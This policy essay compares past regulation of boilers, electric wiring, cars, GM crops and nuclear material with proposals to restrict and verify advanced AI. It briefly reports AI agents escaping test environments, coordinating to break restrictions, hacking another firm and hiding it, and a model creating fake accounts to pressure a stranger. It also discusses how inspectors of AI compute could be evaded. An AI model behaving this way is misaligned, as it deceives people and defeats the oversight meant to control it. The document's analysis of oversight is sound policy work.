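In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much longer Act for steamers carrying passengers. It required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping up the pressure. A high-pressure boiler had to withstand one and a half times its permitted working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test instead of exploding.

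Inspectors now received salaries, and the fees went to the Treasury. Each local board had one expert on hulls and one on boilers. Nine supervising inspectors, who earned $1,500 a year, oversaw the boards. If one board rejected a boat, no other board could pass it until the owner had fixed the defects.

Engineers and pilots needed a one-year licence, which the inspectors could revoke. The inspectors soon used this power. In March 1853 newspapers reported that the Cincinnati board had suspended the licences of pilots involved in a collision in fog. The pilots had tried hard to avoid the collision, but had not sounded their bells and whistles every two minutes as the new rules required.

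The inspectors reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the first figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the first figure were halved, deaths would still have fallen by 60% while traffic was growing.

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi used shipping registers to build a better series for the western rivers and estimated how far passengers and crew had travelled. Their yearly figures add up to approximately these totals.

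| Period | Explosions | Deaths from explosions | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38, before the first law had much time to work | 90 | 940 | 26.5 |
| 1839–52, under the first law | 151 | 1,560 | 9.2 |
| 1853–60, under the second law | 47 | 580 | 2.8 |

Langlois and colleagues' series also casts doubt on some of the higher death tolls. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths from boiler explosions in the eight months before Congress acted, but the series implies only about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

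The death rate fell by about two-thirds between the first two periods, but Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the first law, the 1838 Act. Explosions per mile had been falling since the 1820s as builders and engineers improved their machinery and methods.

The 1852 Act had a measurable effect. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without it. Their projection implies about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but only 47 occurred. Explosions per mile were 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, so the law seems mainly to have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway. It probably saved hundreds of lives in the meantime. A new kind of pump, which came into wide use just before 1852 and kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked, may have caused some of the reduction.

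The law did not prevent the worst disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, certified for 376 passengers, was carrying more than 2,000 people when it exploded near Memphis, killing over 1,100 of them.

Congress took 36 years after the first deadly boiler explosion to pass a law that worked. A lack of knowledge explains the delay only until 1836, when the Franklin Institute reported. France had regulated boilers since 1823, and the Institute's journal had printed the French rules in translation. Congress could have had a better law at any time between 1836 and 1852 by copying those rules.

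### Overhead wires in New York

By the late 1880s thousands of telegraph, telephone and lighting wires hung above the streets of New York. The law already required companies to bury them, but the companies fought it in court. After the blizzard of March 1888 brought down poles all over the city, the Brush Electric Company threatened to leave if it had to put its wires underground, according to a history of the storm by the City University of New York.

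On 11 October 1889 a live wire killed John Feeke, a Western Union lineman, above a busy street corner. His body hung there for more than an hour in front of thousands of people. The mayor ordered the high-voltage arc lights shut off, and a blackout followed, according to History News Network. The courts then stopped protecting the companies, and the poles came down over the next few years.

The blackout was in effect a short moratorium, and it showed how much the city already depended on electric light. New Yorkers were afraid of the wires, but most were not prepared to go back to gas. They wanted the companies to bury the wires, which the companies could do without giving up the business.

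### Edison against Westinghouse

Part of the fear came from a commercial rival. Thomas Edison's company sold direct current at about 110 volts, while George Westinghouse's sold alternating current, which travelled through the streets at 1,000 volts or more before a transformer lowered the voltage for indoor use. Higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so a company could use thinner copper wire and supply customers much farther from the power station. The high-voltage wires were also far more dangerous to touch.

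Edison's assistants and allies took advantage of this. American Heritage's *1889 One Hundred Years Ago* quotes one assistant, Alexander Welsh, who wrote that "death lurks overhead" wherever people see a big white electric light. Harold Brown, an engineer who had help from Edison's laboratory, killed dogs with alternating current in front of reporters and arranged for New York's prisons to use Westinghouse generators for the first electric chairs. The press also wanted Edison to speak out. Joseph Clarke, a New York journalist who had watched Feeke die, wrote to Edison the same day that the public wanted "a strong word from a strong man".

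In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, an article from November 1889 (transcribed on the website Tesla Universe), Edison blamed high-voltage currents for nearly a hundred deaths. He proposed legal limits on voltage, enforced by inspectors as they were for boilers, and said he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely. He argued that companies chose high voltage only to save money. Running forty arc lamps on one circuit required 2,000 volts. Dividing them into four circuits of ten reduced this to 500 volts each, but required two and a half times as much copper.

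Edison was right that people were dying and that the city needed inspectors. But he was wrong to call alternating currents "as unnecessary as they are dangerous", since alternating current made cheap long-distance power possible and now supplies nearly every home in the world. He also said that burying the wires would increase the danger, yet burial became the lasting remedy in New York. He may well have believed all of it, since he had opposed using his own company's patents for an alternating system. However, if the city had simply taken his advice, it would have banned the better technology to deal with bad wiring.

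A competitor's warning can therefore be useful evidence of a danger but a poor guide to the remedy. Competitors often know the technology better than any official, but they also gain if the remedy excludes every product except their own. Edison's side eventually lost. Westinghouse lit the Chicago World's Fair with alternating current in 1893, and by then Edison's old company had become part of General Electric, which also sold alternating-current systems.

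### The insurers' laboratory

The wiring at the Chicago fair worried fire insurers, and William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, went to inspect it. In 1894 he persuaded insurers to pay for a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. It tested wires, switches and later whole appliances, published lists of those that passed, and sent inspectors to factories to check that later batches were as good as the samples it had tested.

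Insurers could charge more for a building with untested equipment or refuse to cover it, and many cities wrote the insurers' wiring rules into their building codes. Manufacturers that wanted to sell in those cities had little choice but to submit their products for testing, even though no federal law required it.

Manufacturers came to pay the laboratory for its tests, just as steamboat owners had paid the inspectors under the 1838 Act. Yet the laboratory kept a reputation for strictness, probably because it was backed by insurers, who could have to pay for a fire if a test was lax. The steamboat inspector got his five dollars whether or not the boiler later burst. Who pays for a check matters less than who loses money if the check is bad, so the same question arises about who would lose money if the outside firms that now audit AI companies did it badly.

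Insurers have little reason to test for harms they don't cover. A lineman's death, for example, cost a fire insurer nothing. It is also hard to tell how many fires the laboratory prevented, because electric wiring was spreading rapidly at the same time as products were improving.

### Motor cars in Britain

Britain restricted motor vehicles on its roads before petrol cars existed. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited heavy steam engines, which frightened horses and damaged roads, to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead.

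These rules made some sense for a ten-ton traction engine, but they made a light petrol car pointless by keeping it slower than a brisk walk. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the rule that someone had to walk ahead of them, and allowed them up to 14 miles an hour, which officials cut to 12. In the month Parliament passed the law, a car giving demonstration rides in London killed Bridget Driscoll, who was probably the first pedestrian in Britain killed by a petrol car.

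The 1865 Act is the one clear case here of strict control in advance, and it is hard to judge. It presumably prevented some accidents, but there were few vehicles to cause them. It probably held back steam carriages more than petrol cars, which had existed for only about ten years when Parliament relaxed the law. Its main defect was that Parliament wrote it for one kind of machine and then applied it to another.

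Parliament then greatly loosened the rules, and in 1930 it abolished the general speed limit for cars. By 1934 road accidents were killing more than 7,000 people a year, and in 1935 Britain introduced a compulsory driving test and a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas.

### Motor cars in the United States

Americans owned about 8,000 cars in 1900 and about 23 million in 1929. States and cities introduced speed limits, number plates and driving licences, but for decades no federal law set safety standards for car design. Manufacturers mostly blamed accidents on drivers.

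In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate committee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. When President Johnson signed it, he said more than 1.5 million Americans had already died on the roads.

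Langlois and colleagues reproduce figures from the National Safety Council for selected years, which show what happened to the risk of driving.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 18.2 |
| 1928–32 | 15.6 |
| 1933–37 | 15.6 |
| 1943–47 | 10.5 |
| 1957 | 6.0 |
| 1967 | 5.5 |
| 1977 | 3.4 |
| 1987 | 2.6 |

If the average car carried two people, the risk per person in the mid-1920s was about the same as that from steamboat boilers under the first law. By 1957 it had fallen by two-thirds, before there were any federal standards for car design. Better brakes, tyres and roads, licences, traffic lights and drivers who had grown up with cars must all have helped. Some of these were regulations, so the fall isn't evidence that the market made cars safe on its own. Total deaths still rose because people drove so much more.

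Estimates of the 1966 Act's effect depend on how far the death rate would have fallen without it. By 1987 the rate would have reached about 3.1 if it had kept falling at its average pace since the mid-1920s, but only about 4.7 at the slower pace of 1957–67. The actual figure was 2.6, so the Act and everything else that changed after 1967 together account for about a sixth of the later fall on the first assumption and about 70% on the second.

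Both shares overstate the Act's effect, since "everything else" includes better emergency care and the national 55 mph speed limit that Congress introduced in 1974. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the Act had saved no lives overall, because drivers in safer cars took more risks and hit more pedestrians. Later studies have mostly found that seat belts and stronger cars do save lives. But the federal rules of 1968 only required manufacturers to fit belts, and no state required adults to wear them until New York did in 1984.

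### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, thought that societies face a dilemma in controlling any new technology. At first they can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers have come to depend on it and resist changing it. He based this view largely on nuclear power, pollution and the motor car.

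*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with several decades of environmental and safety regulation. It finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but that countries have often managed it. A new technology can have familiar dangers. The fumes from a new kind of engine, for example, involve chemistry that is already understood. Campaigning for regulation also often gets easier as an industry grows, because the harm becomes harder to deny and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it.

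The three technologies fit the first half of the dilemma only partly. People knew from the start that boilers burst, that high voltage killed and that cars ran people over. At first they lacked knowledge of the causes and remedies, though for boilers, modestly funded research provided much of it. The dilemma fits slower harms far better. Hardly anyone in 1900 foresaw what exhaust fumes would do to the climate, and it took decades to prove how much harm leaded petrol had done to children.

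The second half also needs qualifying. Steamboat traffic on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, yet Congress still imposed strict rules on it. New York depended on electric light when it forced the companies to bury their wires, and Americans depended on cars in 1966. In each case, the government required a safer version of the technology and let people keep using it. Some western steamboat owners even wanted a better inspection system, provided the government paid for it.

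By then nobody could seriously have proposed doing without steamboats, electric light or cars. Dependence seems to hinder abolishing a technology much more than improving it. Improvement is also easier when the equipment wears out quickly. Most cars on the road meet a new standard within about fifteen years, but a city whose suburbs people can reach only by car may stay that way for a century.

### What carries over to AI

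The history supports a limited argument for adopting a distrusted technology before anyone has shown it to be safe in general. Governments controlled these technologies one use at a time, usually after people had died, and the results were eventually good. But boiler explosions killed about 2,500 people on the western rivers alone before Congress passed a law that worked. The country could withstand learning this way because each accident was local. A boiler explosion killed people on one boat but did not stop the others from running.

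Many uses of AI pose similar risks. A program that misreads scans or a self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist harms particular people in ways that courts and regulators already understand. Officials can deal with such products separately, as they did with boilers and wiring, and can correct a rule that proves as misguided as the one about iron rudder chains. They can also avoid the worst mistake of 1838 by not letting a developer choose the most lenient inspector.

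The comparison fails for accidents that would not stay local. Thousands of organisations may use the same AI model, so a single flaw could affect all of them on the same day, whereas even badly designed boilers burst one at a time. A capable system that escaped its developer's control might do harm that nobody could stop. The law review article similarly says that regulating pollution late can count as a success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime.

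AI is also among the technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities, which the same article describes as especially hard to control. An inspector could specify in advance the pressure a boiler must withstand, but no single test of that kind exists for a general AI model, and its users keep finding new uses for it.

Safety findings may also go out of date faster for AI than they did for steam. The Franklin Institute's findings were still correct when Congress used them sixteen years later, because steam had not changed. Regulators may learn little about an AI model from safety tests on its predecessor from a few months earlier, so a sixteen-year delay would probably leave them with rules for models that nobody uses any more.

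Small steamboat accidents warned of bigger ones, and this year's escapes by AI models from test environments may do the same. But steamboats exploded in front of witnesses, and newspapers reported the explosions within days. An AI model can misbehave inside a company's own computers without anyone outside knowing, so regulators may never hear about the accidents they could learn the most from.

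## Restriction: bans, moratoria and limits

If regulators may never hear about the most instructive accidents, they have a reason to act before accidents happen. They can ban a technology permanently, halt it temporarily, forbid particular uses or limit how much of it anyone may build.

### Four kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Example | What the law must define | Who can detect a breach | How it ends |
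|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Biological weapons, under a 1972 treaty | The forbidden thing | Mostly insiders and spies | Repeal, or a country's withdrawal |
| Moratorium | Switzerland's halt on growing modified crops | The activity, and a date or exit condition | Anyone who can test a plant | On the date or condition, unless parliament extends it |
| Ban on some uses | Britain's 14-day limit on growing human embryos in laboratories | The line between allowed and forbidden uses | Inspectors with access to the laboratory | Parliament moves the line |
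| Cap on scale | The 2015 limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium | A unit and a number | Inspectors who can measure the stock | The term runs out or a party leaves |

The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Western governments properly understood the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

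In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. A national research programme concluded in 2012 that the crops posed no particular danger to health or the environment, but parliament has kept extending the moratorium. The law set an end date but no conditions for lifting the moratorium, so no research finding could end it.

In a House of Lords debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker offered the 14-day limit on embryo research as a precedent for superintelligence, because a committee proposed it long before anyone could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab. The precedent shows that a country can legislate early, but a limit on superintelligence would be harder to define because nobody has a measure of intelligence as clear as a count of days.

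A cap avoids some of this difficulty because officials only need to agree on a quantity. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could hold 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and inspectors could weigh it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limit a year later. The speed limits Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend are caps that rise as evidence comes in.

### Modified crops in the European Union

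The European Union has used several of these restrictions on genetically modified crops. Its law began requiring approval before planting in 1990, and regulators approved a few crops, including an insect-resistant maize called MON 810 in 1998. But shoppers objected when American exporters shipped modified soya mixed with ordinary soya, because they couldn't tell which they were eating. These shipments began in 1996, the year British ministers admitted that BSE had probably infected people.

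The EU approved no new genetically modified organisms for more than five years after October 1998. Approvals stopped because enough governments refused to vote for them, not because of any law. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling genetically modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. The EU passed those rules in 2003, requiring a label on any food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient is modified. The European Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by approving imports of a genetically modified sweetcorn.

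The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" in deciding applications the EU had accepted, and that six countries had banned already approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe, nor did it question the EU's right to require approval first.

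Many governments still did not want the crops. Member states repeatedly failed to reach the required majority for or against them, which left the Commission to decide. In 2015 the EU therefore let each member state refuse cultivation for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use or farm policy. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out within months.

The only genetically modified crop European farmers now grow is MON 810 maize, nearly all of it in Spain and the rest in Portugal. The Spanish crop peaked at about 137,000 hectares in 2013 and has shrunk since, while farmers worldwide plant around 200 million hectares of modified crops. The EU still imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, largely for animal feed and mostly from countries where nearly all soya is modified. Meat, milk and eggs from animals fed modified soya need no GM label, so shoppers who try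 to avoid modified food have probably still eaten a lot of pork from pigs raised on it.

Newer gene-editing techniques can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law on genetically modified crops covered these plants. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to exempt edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced, except those that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide. The agreement would require labels on seed but not on food. The stricter law governs edited crops until the new rules apply, two years after the regulation enters into force.

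Formal approval did little to rebuild trust. In a 2010 Commission survey, six years after approvals resumed, 61% of Europeans disagreed that modified food should be encouraged. Supermarkets mostly kept labelled products off their shelves. By 2019 only 27% chose modified ingredients as one of their main worries about food, behind pesticides and antibiotics. The two surveys asked different questions, though, and people may have worried less because they rarely saw the products.

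One reason for the failure is that the five governments asked for labels, while many citizens objected to something else. Myskja's point about who owns the seeds and who gains from them is relevant here, because labels don't address either question. A moratorium can meet its exit condition without reducing distrust if the condition doesn't address what people are worried about.

The restriction caused losses that are hard to measure. Researchers at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers were forgoing €443 million to €929 million a year, which is less than €2 per inhabitant. The effect on research may have mattered more. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. Neither example includes the harm Wolf describes to farmers in poor countries who avoided modified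 crops because of European rules.

Europe's restriction of genetically modified crops probably didn't protect anyone's health. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the modified crops on the market were more dangerous to eat than others. Europe may have avoided some of the trouble American farmers had with weeds that became resistant to weedkiller after years of heavy spraying on crops engineered to tolerate it. The restriction's main benefit was that it preserved choice. Shoppers could refuse labelled food, farmers could sell an unmodified harvest at a premium, and a country that later changed its mind could still buy the seed.

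### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that combines a permanent ban with a moratorium. The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first definition covers systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work, and the second covers systems that can devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

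An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. That wording might have outlawed products already on sale. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches human abilities. Even with "a broad range" changed to "most", a court would have to decide which tasks to count.

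Proving that a system meets the second definition is even harder, because no laboratory can safely and fully test whether a system could disempower humanity. Prosecutors would have to rely on evidence of its lesser abilities.

The bill therefore also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Stan takes a much milder position on self-modification, calling it a warning sign to watch for. If deception alone were enough for a ban, the bill would cover existing models, since Claude Mythos 5 has already created fake accounts to pressure a stranger.

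The moratorium is simpler and would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose a risk to society as a whole. Counting operations is far easier than measuring intelligence, but the threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing required fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match one of today's paused systems with about 10^24 operations, well below the limit.

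The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems, and its approval before releasing them. Because the end of the pause depends on the government's readiness, it could come before anyone had learned how to control the models. A president could also shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and issuing lax rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

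Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In their summary, Sanders and Casar also threaten companies with the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, and compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill had no number on the day it was introduced, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

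### Data centres and the British bill

Sanders had already introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, which would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or very high power per rack of computers, whatever its owner says it is for.

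That second test is well drafted, because an inspector can apply it without trusting the owner. The Secretary of Energy could also issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. But the bill would leave existing data centres running, so a company could keep training more capable models in them.

The moratorium's exit condition is much more demanding than the one in the superintelligence bill. Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and allow local communities to reject them. A law would then have to end the moratorium expressly. Each demand has supporters, but the moratorium would stay in force if Congress agreed on only three-quarters of them, so each added demand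 brings it closer to a permanent ban.

Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, considered the bill highly unlikely to pass the Senate. Towns and counties have been more willing to act, and several in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina have passed temporary bans. Local officials can easily see whether anyone breaks these bans. But a company turned away by one county can go to another, so local bans help nearby residents more than they improve safety.

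The British bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, but would not pause work on less capable systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September, and ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote the draft. The long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* also provides for monitoring and control powers, which officials would need to find a breach before a superintelligent system exists.

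More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, 15 of them former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill on superintelligence and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused. It was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Sobel presents the bill mainly as a way to make the government face the threat.

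### The case for the American bill, and the polls

Supporters of restrictions first point to accidents at AI companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites a test in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios adds that the agents hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. Casar says that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

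The sponsors also hold the companies to earlier promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments last year. The sponsors claim in their press release that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments. That goes too far, since OpenAI did pause in August, though on terms it set itself.

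Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Opponents disagree with one another. President Trump rejects what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Axios reports that other critics see talk of extinction as more advertising for the industry and want politicians to deal with AI's present effects on people. Their suspicion about motives is reasonable, but a company that exaggerates its product's power may still have a dangerous product.

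Polls show wide support for restrictions, though campaigners produced some of the most striking figures. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the poll in which 64% backed its own statement against superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared almost two weeks before the sponsors introduced the text, so respondents can only have judged a description of the bill. Such a figure deserves little weight unless the question and the poll's funder are known. The AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI development is more neutral, but people who think AI is developing too quickly may still prefer something much milder than 20-year prison sentences.

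### The argument from rivalry

Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answers that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments, which is true but doesn't meet the objection. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. If the United States stops, China and others will carry on.
2. They will then build superintelligence about as soon as the United States would have.
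3. It is worse for Americans if a rival builds it alone than if both countries race.
4. Nobody could check an agreement to stop well enough to rely on it.
5. So the United States should not stop.

The first premise is probably true of a unilateral American ban, but it is much less certain if an American halt depended on a Chinese one. The Senate's data centre bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying this year that they would support a slowdown if others joined. But they speak for companies, and Chinese leaders would have to decide whether China joined.

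The second premise depends on how long the halt lasts. Trump says that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, the country could pause for less time than its lead and still be ahead. Rivals might also slow down without American research to copy, and both of Sanders's bills rely on export controls to slow them further. A permanent ban would eventually use up any lead, even if rivals slowed down.

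Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, disputes the third premise, arguing that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Trump's view that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" depends on the winner being able to control it.

An example with invented numbers shows when each of them is right. Two countries can each build the technology or stop. A country gains 10 if it alone has the technology under control, and loses 10 if only its rival does. If both build and neither loses control, each has an even chance of coming first, so its average payoff is 0. If either loses control, both lose 100. If the chance of losing control is p when one country builds alone, that country can expect 10(1 − p) − 100p. If both stop, each gets 0.

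| Chance of losing control: one builds / both race | Build alone | Stop while the rival builds | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 10% / 15% | −1 | −19 | −15 | Do what the rival does |
| 10% / 20% | −1 | −19 | −20 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

The rivalry argument works in the first row. Each country does better by building, but both end up at −10 when they could have had 0. Both would gain from an agreement, but each would also gain by secretly breaking it, so they would need inspectors. In the second row, neither country wants to build alone, and each needs only to be sure that the other has stopped. In the third row, a country should stop even if its rival keeps building.

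Building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance p passes one in eleven, about 9%. Two governments that agreed on every value in the example could still disagree about p. A leader who thought it was 20% would have to worry that the other side believed it was 2% and would cheat. So even someone persuaded by Browne has reason to want the fourth premise tested.

### How nuclear inspectors check distrustful states

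Sanders cites the nuclear agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev as a precedent. Nuclear inspections are the best evidence on the fourth premise, because governments designed them for countries that expected one another to cheat.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country declares all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. The plants keep accounts by weight. Inspectors count and measure the material, seal containers and review camera footage, and for each period they calculate:

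missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg, receives 100 and ships 80 should have 520 left. If inspectors find 517, the 3 kg difference may be due to theft or measurement error.

The IAEA bases its tolerance for error on how much material a first bomb would take. It sets that amount at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the part that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much fresh material within about a month, roughly the time a country would need to turn it into a weapon. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Bookkeeping alone can't rule out the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium there, so the IAEA also monitors the plant continuously and keeps inspectors on site.

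Iraq evaded the system without using its declared material. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared fuel in place. Elsewhere on the same site, and at other sites the inspectors had never visited, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on equipment to enrich uranium. The inspectors' routine rights covered only declared locations. They got the power to search more widely only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying the equipment away.

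The IAEA then began accepting intelligence from governments and wiping surfaces for dust, since a few particles can reveal what a plant has enriched. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that requires countries that join to declare uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places to resolve doubts, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already on the site. More than 130 countries have brought the protocol into force.

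Better detection did not guarantee compliance. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years' warning from the inspectors but did not prevent the test.

### Counting chips instead of plutonium

AI depends on physical equipment that inspectors could count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Large data centres need power lines and cooling equipment that are visible by satellite. A treaty could require countries to declare their chips, much as they declare uranium, and let inspectors compare sales records with the chips they find in data centres.

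One could derive an equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium from the limit of 10^25 operations in the American bill's pause. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. One H100 would take about 290,000 days to reach the limit, and 10,000 would take about 29 days. Inspectors enforcing that limit would therefore have to notice within a month if 10,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips, had gone missing.

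Those 10,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts, which is below the 20-megawatt threshold in the data centre bill, so inspectors could not rely on the size of a building to find them. Inspectors would also have to monitor large centres from the inside, because the owner of 100,000 declared chips could divert a tenth of them for a month without physically moving any.

Limits on AI training would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear material. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a chip running a hospital's chatbot looks the same as one training a forbidden model. To tell the chips apart, inspectors would need records of what each had computed, which companies and armies will want to keep secret. Unlike enrichment, training leaves no dust for inspectors to sample. Someone can also copy the finished model and carry it across a border with nothing missing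 afterward, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the stockpile. The computing needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, while a bomb will still take about 8 kg of plutonium in 2050, so a treaty that permanently set the training limit at 10^25 operations would be obsolete within a few years.

Undeclared sites would be the main danger, as they were in Iraq. Chip-makers have already sold millions of chips without an international register, and smugglers have moved some of them past American export controls. Inspectors could account for new chips from the factory much more easily than for old ones. Old chips become less useful as better ones appear, so the gap in the register would shrink over several years, unless methods for training on them improved faster.

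The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, including the United States and China. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind the countries that accepted the fewest inspections. The 1987 treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev on medium-range missiles is a closer match. It let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

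Soviet and American inspectors knew what a missile looked like and roughly how large a crate would hold one. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have less to go on, so negotiators could more safely promise to detect large forbidden training runs than to detect every forbidden run. Detecting large runs would answer the fourth premise for a cap on the biggest models, as long as dangerous models still took thousands of chips to train, but not for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which someone might eventually build with a few hundred chips.

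## Checking what developers say

Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot by counting and weighing material, but checking an AI company's safety claims requires finding out what its staff tested, what they saw and whether they followed their own rules. Nearly all of that evidence is on the company's computers, and in an audit an outsider goes in to examine it.

### What an audit needs

An auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "No employee can copy our best model without a second person's approval," rather than a general statement like "Safety is our highest priority." The auditor can test the first claim by sitting down with an employee and trying to copy the model without that approval.

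She also needs a standard to judge the results by. A developer that writes its own standard can pass by promising very little. For example, a company whose policy is to "consider" outside advice before releasing a model can comply by reading the advice and then ignoring it.

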